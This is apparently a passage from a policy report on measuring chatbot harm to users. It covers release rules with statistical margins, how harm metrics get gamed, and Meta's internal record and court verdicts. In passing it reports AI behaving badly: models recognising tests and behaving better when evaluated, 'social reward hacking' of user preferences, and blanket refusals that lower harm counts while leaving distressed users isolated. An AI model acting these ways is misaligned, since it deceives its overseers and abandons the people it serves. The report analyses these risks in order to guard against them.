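AI judges, which grade most of these tests, have known biases. They tend to give higher scores to longer answers, to the answer they see first, and to a confident or apologetic tone, whatever the content. A judge may also miss the same problems as the model it is grading, particularly if the same company made both. When Anthropic tried to reduce sycophancy in Claude's relationship advice, one copy of Claude graded another's replies during training, and automated graders then helped measure the result. The sycophancy fell by half between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but Anthropic says it can't tell how much of that came from the new training. A company can reduce these biases by using judges from different developers, hiding which model wrote each reply, and having clinicians regularly grade a random sample.

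Models may also recognise that they are being tested and behave better than usual. OpenAI names this as a limitation of its broader alignment tests on Astra, which check whether the model stays within its instructions and permissions. This could also happen in tests of emotional reliance, especially if the simulated user spells perfectly and lists textbook symptoms one after another. Basing the tests on real conversations makes them more realistic. A company should also compare test scores with the rate of bad replies after release. If the scores keep improving and that rate doesn't, the tests are no longer useful.

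### Signs and outcomes

Even a perfect classifier can only count what people write. Someone may tell a chatbot that it understands them better than anyone and then go out to dinner with friends. Someone else may use it only for recipes and homework but spend so much time on their phone that their marriage falls apart. Anthropic notes a similar limit in its study of emotional use, which measured the language in single conversations, not how people felt or what happened to them later.

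The chatbot can also change what people reveal. A colder model might lead lonely users to stop talking about their feelings, and the rate of emotional signs would then fall whether they had found human company or moved to a companion app. As with dependence questionnaires, a company needs to check its labels against what later happens to people. It could survey random samples of flagged and unflagged users over several months. If the two groups do equally well, the company should stop treating the label as a measure of harm.

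### The privacy cost of scanning

People tell chatbots things they have not told their doctors, and automated scanning examines those disclosures for purposes the user may not have thought about. Keeping staff from reading the conversations helps, but the labels the scan assigns are sensitive too. A record that an account holder may be manic is health information even if the company has deleted the conversation.

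Stronger privacy protection can make slow harms harder to see. The OpenAI and MIT researchers stored only labels, but linked them to internal user identifiers so that they could follow each person for up to three months. Sharma and colleagues examined only single conversations, which exposes less about each user but can't show someone becoming more dependent from one month to the next.

Measuring how often a harm occurs requires checking far fewer conversations than responding to it. Anthropic runs a classifier on active Claude conversations and shows a banner with helplines when it detects a risk of suicide or self-harm. The classifier has to check everyone's conversations to find the people who need help. A company that only wants to know the rate can check a random sample of users. If the error rates of the classifier in the earlier example are known, a sample of about 2.4 million users,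 or one in 500 of the 1.2 billion people who now use ChatGPT each week, would be enough to estimate a rate of 0.15 percent to within a tenth of its value.

Scanning may also discourage people from asking for help. If users learn that a remark about suicide could alert someone, some will stop making such remarks, and the measured rate will fall even though nobody is safer. Not telling users about the scanning would be worse. In one of Common Sense Media's tests, ChatGPT told a supposed 16-year-old that it would not contact their parents, although the account was linked to a parent and alerts were on. A teenager who relied on that promise and then found out that a parent had been alerted might never again confide in a chatbot, or perhaps even in an adult.

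A company can limit these drawbacks by telling users plainly what it scans for, deleting the text of sampled conversations once it has labelled them, and keeping the labels away from the teams that handle advertising and growth. It could follow individuals over several months only with their consent. People who consent will differ from those who don't, so the company would still need the anonymous sample to estimate how common a harm is among all its users.

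## Making harm measures count in a release decision

Suppose a company has surveyed its users, run a long experiment and checked users' conversations with its chatbot. It finds that an update raises ratings, slightly increases loneliness and has no clear effect on suicidal crises. When OpenAI launched the flattering version of GPT-4o, it had no measure of harm to weigh against the good results. This company has one, but must still decide how much weight to give it, which depends on what a release is supposed to achieve.

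### Four views of what should govern a release

One view is that users should decide. Adults know their own lives better than a product team does, and they want very different things from a chatbot. Their choices and ratings show what they want without anyone at the company having to approve of it. Fortune (2025) reported that when critics attacked OpenAI's decision to allow erotic content, Sam Altman replied that the company is "not the elected moral police of the world". OpenAI says its staff describe this policy as "Treat our adult users like adults".

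This view works best if people's wants exist before the product does. Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* that a relationship with a chatbot changes what people want. They describe "social reward hacking", in which an AI's social cues shape a user's preferences in ways that raise a short-term reward, such as conversation length, but harm long-term wellbeing. The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, which compared friendly and formal models, gives some support to the claim that these relationships change wants. A month with a friendly model made people keener on AI companionship, while a single conversation had no detectable effect a month later. A company that releases whatever users ask for may therefore be responding to demand that its last release created.

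Asking users again later still leaves the judgement to them, but they have more information by then. Sharma and colleagues report that some Claude users who regretted sending messages it had drafted wrote things like "I should have listened to my own intuition". A thumbs-up given before the message was sent would not have recorded this regret. But later judgements can also be wrong. Most of the users who had acted on a false belief still held it and expressed no regret. People also regret following good advice that turned out badly, such as making a sensible job application that ended in rejection.

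Measuring wellbeing can reveal harm that users neither notice nor regret, such as lost sleep or fewer evenings with friends. However, people care about more than wellbeing. They may want the truth about their marriage even if they know it will make them miserable for months. A company that aimed for wellbeing would also have to decide what wellbeing is. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on designing AI for human flourishing, leaves open who has the standing to define flourishing and when a system may resist what a user wants for their long-term good. Sharma and colleagues hold that people have to discover their own values, so an AI that substitutes its judgement for theirs may disempower them even if the aim is to help them.

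The most modest view is that a company should limit serious harms and leave everything else to choice. People who disagree about the good life mostly agree that a chatbot should not deepen a psychosis or help someone plan a suicide. Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, think that attending only to harms is too narrow. A news app that bans false stories still has to choose which true ones to show, and a company that stops its chatbot from feeding delusions still has to decide how warm the chatbot should be. A limit on serious harms also misses mild ones that affect millions of people, such as becoming a little less willing to apologise.

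A release rule can draw on all four views. The limit on serious harms should come first, because it has the widest support and these harms are the hardest to undo. Among versions that pass, the company could prefer the one that users judge best after several weeks. Wellbeing surveys can serve as another guardrail, with a looser margin because they are less precise. Ratings given on the spot are useful for finding broken replies but are a poor way to choose between two personalities.

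### When adults value what experts distrust

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model, and many users protested under the hashtag #keep4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) describes their posts. One user believed their companion, Rui, existed only on GPT-4o. Another defended the relationship as "a bond that matters". OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users, then announced its retirement in early 2026.

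These users have a serious case against experts who would limit such relationships for the users' own good. People who find the attachments sad often have plenty of company themselves. A survey of 404 regular users of AI companions, cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, found that the most common reasons for continuing were enjoyment and curiosity. In the four-week trial, the largest group (45 percent) came to like the AI more and also to miss it more, as people do with most things they enjoy. The worry that AI will displace human relationships also applies less to people who have none. In about a quarter of the patterns of heavy reliance that Sharma and colleagues examined, users' other support was absent, estranged or rejected. Taking a companion away from these people could hurt them more than leaving it alone, and a metric that counted attachment but not loss would miss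 that harm.

In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Alex Ambrose (2026) of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, warns legislators against adopting an "addiction" narrative, setting legal time limits and scapegoating sycophancy. Ambrose argues that rules borrowed from social media would fail to protect children and would at the very least inconvenience adults.

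If a company treated every defence of a companion as a sign that attachment had clouded the user's judgement, no user could ever show that the experts were wrong. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) relays one researcher's warning that a model tuned for emotional attunement can lead people to oppose its withdrawal, and suggests reading the protest as grief instead of a rational assessment of lost abilities. That may be true of some users.

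Regret is a fairer test because users apply it themselves. A company could ask attached users after three months whether they would choose the same relationship again, and whether it has taken more of their time than they wanted. If most are content and their sleep and friendships have held up, the company should leave them alone, however odd its staff find the relationship. If many wish the chatbot had been less clingy, making it less clingy respects their wishes. The test fails for people with delusions, who may never regret the relationship, so the company has to limit serious harms without waiting for users to regret them.

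Companies can also help users make an informed choice, for example by telling them that in a month-long trial, friendlier models left users sadder when conversations ended and did not measurably improve their emotional health. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* proposes timers, session limits and scheduled breaks that users set for themselves, and a chatbot that points out when a request conflicts with a preference the user stated earlier. Someone who had asked to stop chatting at midnight would get a reminder at one in the morning but could ignore it. Stray and colleagues point out that people can feel in control of a system even when the controls do nothing, so companies should check that these controls work.

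Neither argument from choice applies easily to minors. A 14-year-old has less experience to draw on when judging a relationship that may last for years, and regret at 20 comes too late to help. OpenAI prioritizes teenagers' safety over their privacy and freedom. Even Ambrose, who opposes banning chatbots for minors, wants better parental controls and specific measures for conversations where children express suicidal thoughts.

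The paternalism objection is stronger against removing an existing companion than against declining to launch a clingier version. Removing a companion someone has talked to for a year overrides a choice that person has made, while declining a launch takes away nothing users already had. A company can therefore be strict about new releases and still retire old models slowly, with plenty of notice.

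### A release rule with numbers

Suppose a company gives an update to 300,000 users and keeps another 300,000 on the old version. A classifier flags signs of serious harm in 0.150 percent of the old group and 0.165 percent of the new one, which is 450 people and 495. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how far chance alone might move it, is:

SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁) ÷ n + p₂(1 − p₂) ÷ n]

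Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and n is the number of users in each group. The standard error is about 0.010 percentage points. The 95 percent confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, from about −0.005 to +0.035 percentage points.

The update fails because the interval extends well beyond the non-inferiority margin the company had set, which was 0.015 points, a tenth of the old rate. A company that blocked only proven harm would release the update, because the interval includes zero and so the rise is not statistically significant. Among 1.2 billion weekly users, a rise of 0.015 points would mean 180,000 more flagged people a week, and the interval runs from 60,000 fewer to 420,000 more. Some flags will be false alarms, so these are not counts of confirmed harm.

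Schultzberg and colleagues describe how Spotify uses both the non-inferiority test and a deterioration test, which looks for clear evidence that a metric has got worse. In their example, crashes get only the deterioration test. If a chatbot company treats harm the same way, its users bear the risk when the data are unclear, whereas a non-inferiority test shifts that risk to the company through delayed launches. The table applies both tests to five possible results, with an old rate of 0.150 percent and a margin of 0.015 percentage points.

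| Users per group | Estimated change (points) | 95% interval | Deterioration test | Non-inferiority test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | +0.015 | −0.005 to +0.035 | Passes | Fails |
| 300,000 | 0 | −0.020 to +0.020 | Passes | Fails |
| 1,050,000 | 0 | −0.010 to +0.010 | Passes | Passes |
| 1,050,000 | +0.015 | +0.004 to +0.026 | Fails | Fails |
| 5,000,000 | +0.006 | +0.001 to +0.011 | Fails | Passes |

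The second row shows a flaw in the company's plan. With 300,000 users per group, an update fails even if the two groups' measured rates are identical, and a harmless update would pass only about a third of the time. To give a harmless update an 80 percent chance of passing, the company needs about 1.04 million users per group. That is feasible with 1.2 billion weekly users, but a smaller company might have to openly accept a wider margin. If a rule keeps failing harmless updates, managers will start granting exceptions and will soon grant them to harmful updates too.

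Adding guardrails makes this worse. If a rule has five guardrails and a harmless update has an independent 80 percent chance of passing each, it will pass all five only 33 percent of the time. Schultzberg and colleagues show that a company needs more statistical power for each guardrail, but not a stricter significance threshold, because all of them have to pass. With five guardrails, each needs 96 percent power to guarantee 80 percent overall. In this example, that takes about 1.8 million users per group.

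As with flattery, small increases can add up across updates. Ten updates that each raise the rate by 0.01 percentage points could all pass in large enough tests, yet together they would raise it from 0.15 to 0.25 percent. The company therefore also needs a holdout group on an older version.

Some companies avoid multiple tests by combining their metrics into a single score. If higher satisfaction can offset more harm in that score, a popular enough update will always get through, even though the people who enjoy it are mostly not the people it harms. But a strict guardrail could block an update for slightly increasing users' attachment to the AI, even if the update also halves the number of bad replies to suicidal users. An exception is reasonable in that case because the benefit is also a reduction in serious harm. Before launching the update, the company should record how much of one harm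 it is accepting to reduce the other.

OpenAI's recent launches show how much the wording of a release rule matters. *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the ChatGPT models released that August, uses "comparable" to mean that there was no statistically significant difference. In difficult tests with simulated users, 3.9 percent of the GPT-5.6 Sol model's messages broke the company's rules on emotional reliance, up from 1.1 percent for the model it replaced, and OpenAI classed the two as comparable. For self-harm, the share rose from 3.3 to 9.9 percent, a statistically significant increase. OpenAI released the model anyway, citing online experiments that showed no increase in undesirable replies, and promised to investigate why the two kinds of test disagreed. It had given the same reason and made the same promise five months earlier, when the *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) also reported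 worse results on self-harm.

The decision may have been right, since replies to real users are better evidence than a test designed to provoke failures. But when a company observes no increase, its test may have ruled out a large one or may have been too small to detect it. The August card gives no confidence interval for the online result, and OpenAI had warned in its GPT-5.1 card that such measurements have wide error bars. If OpenAI published the interval and the largest increase it had decided beforehand to accept, readers could tell which had happened.

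### Groups that need their own figures

An update can pass this rule and still harm the people most at risk. Suppose that in a given week, 3 percent of the heaviest users (the top 1 percent) show signs of serious harm, compared with 0.12 percent of everyone else. An update cuts the rate among everyone else to 0.108 percent but raises it among the heaviest users to 4 percent. The overall rate falls from 0.149 to 0.147 percent. A company with 1.2 billion weekly users would report an improvement even though 120,000 more of its heaviest users showed signs of serious harm that week.

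A company should therefore apply the rule separately to the heaviest users, identified by their use before the test began. If the rate is 3 percent and the margin is a tenth of that, about 51,000 of these users per group are enough for 80 percent power.

Minors need separate figures partly because the standard for them is different. OpenAI applies stricter limits to teenagers on topics such as emotional reliance and eating disorders. In the under-18 tests of the August update, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on eating disorders rose from 63.5 to 80.8 percent, while its score on emotional reliance fell from 93.7 to 92.1 percent, a change that was not statistically significant. An average of the six teen categories would have shown only an improvement. Companies often have to guess users' ages, so the adult figures will include some teenagers misclassified as adults.

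The third group is people who showed signs of distress before the test, since a reply that is harmless to most users can be dangerous to them. Stray and colleagues ask whether a recommender system that can infer that a user has an eating disorder should refuse to show them the dieting videos they want, if research shows that such videos make the illness worse. The same question arises when a user asks a chatbot for a very low-calorie meal plan. The right target may also differ for this group. Sharma and colleagues, who otherwise put great weight on people's autonomy, write that immediate safety should come first for users in an acute crisis.

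The company should choose a few groups in advance and avoid adding more after seeing the results. If it checks twenty groups at the usual 5 percent threshold, it should expect about one false alarm even when the update changes nothing. A team that wanted to launch could then dismiss a real warning as the expected false alarm.

### How a harm metric can be gamed

Once a harm metric can block a launch, teams have a reason to lower it, and training may lower it in ways nobody intended. The simplest way to lower it is to narrow the definition of harm. If a classifier stops counting hints of suicidal thinking and counts only explicit plans, the rate drops even if the conversations haven't changed. Clinicians can catch this by regularly reading a random sample of conversations that the classifier did not flag. If the flagged rate halves while they find more harm in the unflagged sample, the rate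 fell because the classifier is missing harm it used to count.

Refusing to talk about difficult subjects also reduces the number of harmful replies. *Even GPT Can Reject Me* (2025) describes users who found abrupt refusals "arbitrary" or said they had to "fight with AI to get empathy". It argues that a refusal meant to prevent physical harm can leave someone in severe distress isolated, which may raise the risk. In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang and Qian (2026) surveyed 53 people and interviewed 16, including users and mental health professionals. They found that how people experience a refusal depends on what they expected, how the chatbot words it, what other help it offers and what happens next. The study is small, but it gives a good reason not to score refusals only by whether they followed company policy.

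The obvious paired measure is how often the model refuses or lectures people with legitimate requests. In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI already plots safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones, and reports that Astra improved on both. A model that became safer only by refusing more would score lower on helpfulness.

Helpline referral rates are just as easy to inflate. Some tests, such as VERA-MH, credit a chatbot for directing a suicidal user to a crisis line or emergency care, but the user may refuse. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) tested how 17 chatbots responded to such refusals at three levels of severity. Its researchers believe it is the first study to do so. A company could track the quality of replies after a refusal alongside its referral rate. It could also ask users who agree to a follow-up whether they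 contacted anyone.

The hardest kind of gaming to spot is driving distressed users away. Suppose 1,500 of a million users show signs of serious harm, and an update makes the chatbot so cold that 300 of them leave. The rate among the remaining users falls from 0.15 to 0.12 percent, although nobody has got better. The rate would also fall to 0.12 percent if the company attracted 250,000 new users who only wanted help with code. Reporting rates for fixed groups of users would expose the effect of the new users. To detect the departures, the company should track how many of the people who showed distress before the update still use the chatbot, and ask a sample of those who left whether they found help elsewhere.

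## Who answers inside the firm when harm goes unmeasured

A release rule does little good unless somebody with authority has to answer for the harm metric. Meta's case is unusually well documented because lawsuits and Senate investigations have made many of its executives' emails public. Its researchers measured a good deal of harm to teenagers, but they could not make anyone act on it.

### Béjar's message

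On 5 October 2021 Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee who had leaked internal research, testified to the US Senate. Zuckerberg replied in a note, reposted online as *Mark Zuckerberg's full response re FB whistleblower testimony*. He asked why a company that wanted to ignore research would have built an industry-leading research programme.

Arturo Béjar, whose team had worked on Instagram's survey of bad experiences, read the note and emailed Zuckerberg that evening, copying in chief operating officer Sheryl Sandberg, chief product officer Chris Cox and Mosseri. In the message, *Gap in our understanding of harm and bad experiences* (Béjar, 2021), he gave the survey's main results and asked what would follow if enforcing the rules dealt with only "a single digit percentage of what is harming people". He wanted the company to fund work on which content caused bad experiences, how much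 of it broke the rules, and which product changes would help. He added that he might be wrong and that he knew the executives cared about users.

Sandberg expressed sympathy for Béjar's daughter, whose experience he had described, but proposed nothing. Mosseri asked for a meeting. Zuckerberg never replied, according to the *Written Testimony of Arturo Bejar* (2023). KSL's *Execs ignored the damage Instagram does to teens, Meta whistleblower tells Congress* reports that Béjar left the company later that month.

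Béjar told senators that for Meta, "a problem that is not measured is a problem that doesn't exist". In his experience, even after Instagram had measured the problem with a very large survey, no executive had the job of bringing the numbers down. In 2023 Béjar testified that Meta still had no goal for reducing these harms.

Safety work that nobody owns can also disappear. Before 2015, Béjar's team at Facebook built a tool that asked teenagers what had happened and how they felt, then offered specific help. As the team improved it, the share of 13- and 14-year-olds who completed the questions rose from 11 to 82 percent. When he came back in 2019, the tool was gone, and nobody on the Instagram wellbeing team knew about the earlier work.

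### Requests for wellbeing staff

According to the Massachusetts attorney general's complaint in *Massachusetts v. Meta*, Meta vice president David Ginsberg asked Zuckerberg in April 2019 for more engineers to build tools against problematic use, citing growing evidence that the platforms' average effect on wellbeing was negative. Susan Li, now the chief financial officer, replied that the leadership had declined to fund the work. The complaint also alleges that Mosseri and Fidji Simo, who then ran the Facebook app, called the lack of investment the "main problem".

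Claims Journal's *Zuckerberg Turned Down 2021 Request for More Child-Safety Staff* (2024) reports that Nick Clegg, then vice president of global affairs, tried again in August 2021, asking for 45 more people to work on bullying, harassment, self-harm and other threats to children. Sandberg and Cox supported him. Clegg told Zuckerberg that the existing work was understaffed and fragmented. In November he sent a smaller request, noting that the company had not funded the first. Sandberg supported him again but warned of "overall budgeting issues". According to the complaint, Li replied that staffing was too constrained.

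Meta added more than 13,000 jobs that year, so Clegg's 45 would have been about one in 290 of them. At a hearing in January 2024, Senator Richard Blumenthal put the request at 45 to 84 engineers and the cost of 84 at about $50 million, against a quarterly profit of $9.2 billion, according to his office's *Blumenthal to Meta CEO*. That is nearly $600,000 per engineer, which is plausible only as a yearly cost, so a year of the full team would have cost about half a percent of one quarter's profit. Clegg's assistant wrote in a memo that the request "lost out to the various other pressures and priorities".

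The complaint says that Meta then disbanded its Responsible Innovation Team, which looked for potential harms in new products, in September 2022. It says the company also dismissed at least 16 members of Instagram's wellbeing group and cut more than 100 jobs in trust, integrity and responsibility.

Meta responds that it spends heavily on safety. In testimony prepared for the 2024 hearing, Zuckerberg said that about 40,000 people worked on safety and security and that the company had spent more than $20 billion on this since 2016. These totals cover all safety and security work, so they don't show how many engineers could change a product that was hurting people even though it broke no rules. In 2021, Emily Dalton Smith, a vice president of product, wrote that Meta had invested significantly in research but that its "biggest gap" was getting the findings into product plans.

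Meta's product teams had clear targets. The campaign group Tech Oversight (2025) quotes a 2024 document that calls acquiring new teenage users "mission critical" to Instagram. The Massachusetts complaint describes an experiment in which changes to recommendations meaningfully reduced young users' exposure to harmful content. The state alleges that Meta did not adopt the changes because they came with "a clear engagement cost".

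Zuckerberg made some decisions himself. In November 2019 Margaret Gould Stewart, a vice president of product design, proposed banning camera filters that imitate plastic surgery. Staff consulted 21 outside experts, who generally thought the filters were a cause for concern, especially for girls. A meeting with Zuckerberg to discuss the ban, scheduled for 2 April 2020, was cancelled the day before, and he rejected the ban by email. He wrote that there was clear demand for the filters and that he had seen "no data" showing harm.

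The state calls that statement false. Zuckerberg may have meant that expert opinion is not a measurement of harm, which is true. But his decision put the burden of proof on the staff who wanted protection, and the company controlled whether anyone would collect the data. Stewart replied that she would support the decision but wanted to say "for the record" that she thought it was wrong.

The state chose which messages to include in the complaint, and a trial is unlikely to test that selection. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced in *AG Campbell Reaches Landmark Settlement with Meta* that the case had settled, subject to court approval. The emails about Clegg's request are better sourced, because Meta gave them to Congress after six senators demanded them in a letter published by Senator Richard Blumenthal's office (2023).

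### Who can stop a chatbot release

AI developers also have staff who notice problems, managers with growth goals and executives who settle disputes. OpenAI has added several safety bodies, but most of them only advise. The table lists their powers as the company described them in 2025.

| Who | Role | Power over a release that harms wellbeing |
|---|---|---|
| Model behaviour staff | Shape and test the model's manner | Advise |
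| Head of ChatGPT | Runs the product and sets its goals | Can presumably delay a launch, but is also responsible for growth |
| Safety Advisory Group | Reviews biological, chemical, cyber and self-improvement risks | Advises; wellbeing is not among the risks it tracks |
| Expert Council on Well-Being and AI | Eight outside specialists | Advises |
| Chief executive and senior leaders | Make the final management decision | Can stop a release |
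| Safety and Security Committee | Oversees safety for the board | Can stop a release |

OpenAI's managers knew that testers were uneasy about the flattering version of GPT-4o but launched it anyway. That autumn the company merged its model behaviour team into the larger group that trains models after their initial training. This could give the team's concerns more influence on training, or could make them easier to overlook among other goals. When OpenAI announced the expert council in October 2025, it said it remained responsible for its own decisions. An outside council can still be useful, particularly for choosing what to measure, but its members rely on the company for information.

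The Safety and Security Committee has much more formal power. Under commitments OpenAI made to the attorneys general of Delaware and California in October 2025, the committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. Emotional reliance could fall within its remit, since OpenAI tests for it before releases. But a board committee meets occasionally and relies on reports from staff, who had no sycophancy measurement to report in April 2025.

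Other developers also reserve their most formal procedures for catastrophes. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and a designated officer decide whether a model's safeguards are adequate, but the policy concerns dangers such as biological weapons. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect a majority of the board, but that power does not give it approval over individual launches. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. The addition addresses models that could change people's beliefs in high-stakes situations and cause severe harm on a large scale, so it would not cover one lonely user's gradual dependence.

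The role of Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, is again in dispute. Benzinga (2026) covered an allegation that he had overruled safety staff on teenagers' access to chatbots. Meta spokesman Andy Stone replied that the documents cited in the original story contradicted its headline.

### What the law asks of directors and managers

Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, so their directors have a duty of oversight named after Caremark, a health-care company whose shareholders sued its board in the 1990s. Under the test that Delaware's Supreme Court adopted in 2006, directors are liable if they utterly failed to set up any system for reporting problems to the board, or set one up and consciously ignored it. Shareholders must prove bad faith, which is hard, and most of these cases fail.

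Blue Bell, an ice cream maker, sold products that caused a listeria outbreak in which three people died. Its managers had received warnings about contamination, but its board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about the subject. In 2019 the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a shareholder lawsuit against the directors to proceed, because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream. In 2023 a lower Delaware court held, in a case about sexual harassment at McDonald's, that officers also have a duty of oversight within their own areas.

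A chatbot company's board that never received any information about suicidal users would look a lot like Blue Bell's, but a board that saw a flawed metric every quarter would probably not be liable, because courts test the board's good faith rather than the quality of its statistics. Courts have also applied the duty mainly to breaches of law and have been reluctant to punish boards for misjudging business risks. A failure to measure emotional reliance would therefore be hard to challenge unless another law required the company to control that reliance. Any damages normally go to the company, not to the users it harmed.

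OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public benefit and the interests of people the company affects. This gives directors more freedom to delay a profitable release, but users have little power to demand a delay because only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce that duty.

Britain's Online Safety Act holds individual managers responsible more directly. Ofcom, the regulator, can demand information from a company and require it to name a senior manager responsible for the response. That manager commits a crime if the company doesn't comply and the manager failed to take all reasonable steps to prevent this. Company officers can also be liable if they consent to the company defying certain orders about children's safety, or if their neglect leads to it.

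The UK's Online Safety Act requires services that children are likely to use to assess the risks to children, including risks from features that affect how much they use the service. But a manager who truthfully told Ofcom that the company had no figures on emotional reliance would have answered Ofcom's question. The Act was written for search engines and for services where users share content, so a private chatbot could fall outside it. In February 2026 the government said it would extend the duties on illegal content to all chatbots, but most emotional reliance involves nothing illegal.

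The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to imposing a duty to measure harm. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess systemic risks every year, and before launching features likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks expressly include serious harm to people's mental wellbeing. Each company must have a compliance function that is independent of its operations, with a head who reports directly to the board or its equivalent. That body must approve the company's risk policies at least once a year, and no one can remove the compliance head without its approval.

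A company that never looked for harm to wellbeing could break the EU's Digital Services Act, although the law doesn't say which surveys or experiments to run. The company, not its directors, would pay any fine, which can reach 6 percent of worldwide turnover. The duties begin four months after the European Commission designates a service. In 2025 OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users for ChatGPT's search feature, well above the threshold for designation, but it is less clear how far the Act covers private conversations that don't involve search.

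### The verdicts in Los Angeles and New Mexico

Two juries decided cases against Meta in the same week of March 2026. In the Los Angeles addiction trial, the 20-year-old plaintiff said social media had worsened her mental health. The jury found that negligence by Meta and Google's YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her. It awarded her $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million as punishment, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026).

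American law largely shields platforms from responsibility for what their users post, so the plaintiff's lawyers focused on design features such as autoplay and endless scrolling. They also showed jurors internal documents, including projections of time spent on Instagram. Jurors don't have to explain their verdict, so nobody can tell how much those documents influenced it. In June, the judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Meta appealed in July, and Google said it would too. Meta maintains that teenagers' mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app".

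New Mexico sued Meta under its consumer protection law. Newsday (2026) reports that the state's evidence included undercover accounts in which investigators posed as children, and internal correspondence about child safety. Meta's lawyers argued that the company disclosed risks and worked to remove harmful material, but the jury decided that Meta had misled the public and taken unfair advantage of children's inexperience.

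The penalty depended on an unusual count of young users. The judge told jurors to count people under 18 in the state who used the platforms because they had not been properly informed of the risks, or who would have stayed away if they had been. MLex reports that the jury found 37,500 violations and made a similar finding for the second claim, which doubled the total to 75,000. At the maximum of $5,000 each, the penalty came to $375 million. One juror called the 37,500 figure a compromise. It equals about a fifth of the roughly 195,000 New Mexicans aged 13 to 17 who used Instagram in a typical month in early 2024. Meta's share price rose 5 percent in early trading after the verdict.

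Judge Bryan Biedscheid of New Mexico's First Judicial District Court then held a second trial, without a jury, on whether the platforms were a public nuisance. In August he ruled that they were and ordered Meta to pay another $567 million, most of it for treatment. His *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) relies heavily on Meta's own research. A 2020 presentation, drawing on nearly 80 internal studies, described teenagers as very vulnerable to novelty and reward. Another, from 2022, reported that 18.3 percent of teenage Instagram users showed behaviour associated with problematic use in a week, and that 7.4 percent used the app at hours when they should probably have been asleep. A third, from 2023, noted that engagement had an especially strong influence on what teenagers saw.

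The judge also found that the prevalence figures Meta publishes don't adequately inform the public about the risks to young users, partly because people had trouble finding them and partly because of what they measured. He cited an expert witness, Nathaniel Lubin, who testified that the reports assess Meta's ability to detect problems rather than how common the problems are. A company can therefore publish a metric for years and still lose in court because the metric doesn't show how common the harm is.

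The judge's findings on cause are easier to dispute. He accepted an estimate that one in ten New Mexicans aged 11 to 17 had a mental health problem they would not have had without social media. The estimate came from published studies and a state survey adjusted for other factors. But in the Facebook and Instagram experiments, staying away improved adults' emotional state only slightly, and correlational methods often gave wrong answers. Teenagers may react more strongly than adults, but adjusting a survey for known differences is a weak basis for such a large claim. Meta's experts testified that the research does not establish that social media causes such harm. The judge thought their approach was too restrictive and preferred to consider all the evidence together.

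ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) reports that the order limits New Mexicans under 18 to 90 hours a month, restricts AI chatbots, and requires warnings and hidden like counts. The order does not restrict endless scrolling or autoplay, because Meta's competitors use them too. Meta said it would appeal, which the state's attorney general expects to take "months, if not years", according to Source NM. Overturned's *Meta to Make Platform Changes and Pay Nearly $1 Billion* (2026) reports that the order's five-year term pauses during an appeal. Bracy's *Meta, US attorneys general reach multibillion dollar settlement* reports that Meta agreed later in August to a separate settlement with dozens of states, worth up to $17.1 billion.

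### The incentive not to know

Meta's research on teenagers strengthened New Mexico's case against it. Executives saw early that such research could be used against the company. *Meta questioned continuing research in light of leaks, US documents show* (Hughes and Swift, 2026) reports that in September 2021, as newspapers published leaked research, Zuckerberg asked senior managers whether the company should stop studying harm to users' mental health. According to an article by 9to5Mac, he also thought that reporting more child abuse material than Apple made the problem look worse on Meta's platforms and brought Meta more criticism.

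He had a point about the criticism. Meta had already ended Project Mercury by then, and former safety researchers later told Congress that the company had halted studies of children using its virtual reality products.

How much a company's ignorance helps it in court depends on the claim. New Mexico's public nuisance statute applies to someone who "knowingly" creates a nuisance, so internal research can help the state. In a negligence case, a company can also lose over dangers it should have known about, and a jury may decide that a careful company would have looked for them. For other claims, disclosure can help the company. New Mexico's jury counted teenagers whom Meta had not properly informed, and a company that had published its research could have argued that the number was much smaller.

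Still, a company may conclude that it is cheaper not to study harm. Suppose losing a lawsuit would cost a chatbot company $100 million. With no research on file, it has a 10 percent chance of losing, so its expected cost is $10 million. A study costs $2 million and would find harm. If the company then ignores the result, its chance of losing rises to 40 percent, and its total expected cost is $42 million. If it fixes the product, it gives up $20 million in revenue but its chance of losing falls to 5 percent, and its total expected cost is $27 million. These figures are invented, but they show how different legal remedies could change the choice.

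| Legal rule | Don't study | Study and ignore | Study and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| No special rule | **$10m** | $42m | $27m |
| Courts can't use the research | **$10m** | $12m | $27m |
| Expected penalty of $25m for not measuring | $35m | $42m | **$27m** |
| Both | $35m | **$12m** | $27m |

The bold figure in each row is the company's cheapest choice. Protecting research from courts does not lead this company to study harm. If a penalty then forces it to measure harm, the protection makes it cheapest to ignore the result. The company fixes the product only when it has a duty to measure harm and the research can still be used as evidence. Even then, if the fix were too expensive, costing $50 million in revenue for example, the company would risk the penalty for not measuring.

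### Duties, protections and whistleblowers

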